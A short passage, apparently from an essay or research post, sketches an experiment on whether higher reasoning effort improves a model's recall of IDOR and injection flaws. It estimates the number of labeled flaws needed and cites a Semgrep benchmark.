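A direct test would run one model on the same labeled applications with reasoning off, at low effort, and at high effort, keeping the scaffold and prompt unchanged. If each setting had its own set of flaws, researchers would need about 290 per set for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 20% to 30%. Using the same flaws at every setting would reduce that number, and Semgrep's August 2026 benchmark already has 144 labeled IDORs. Including injection flaws from the same applications would show whether longer reasoning narrows the gap or raises recall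 on both classes.
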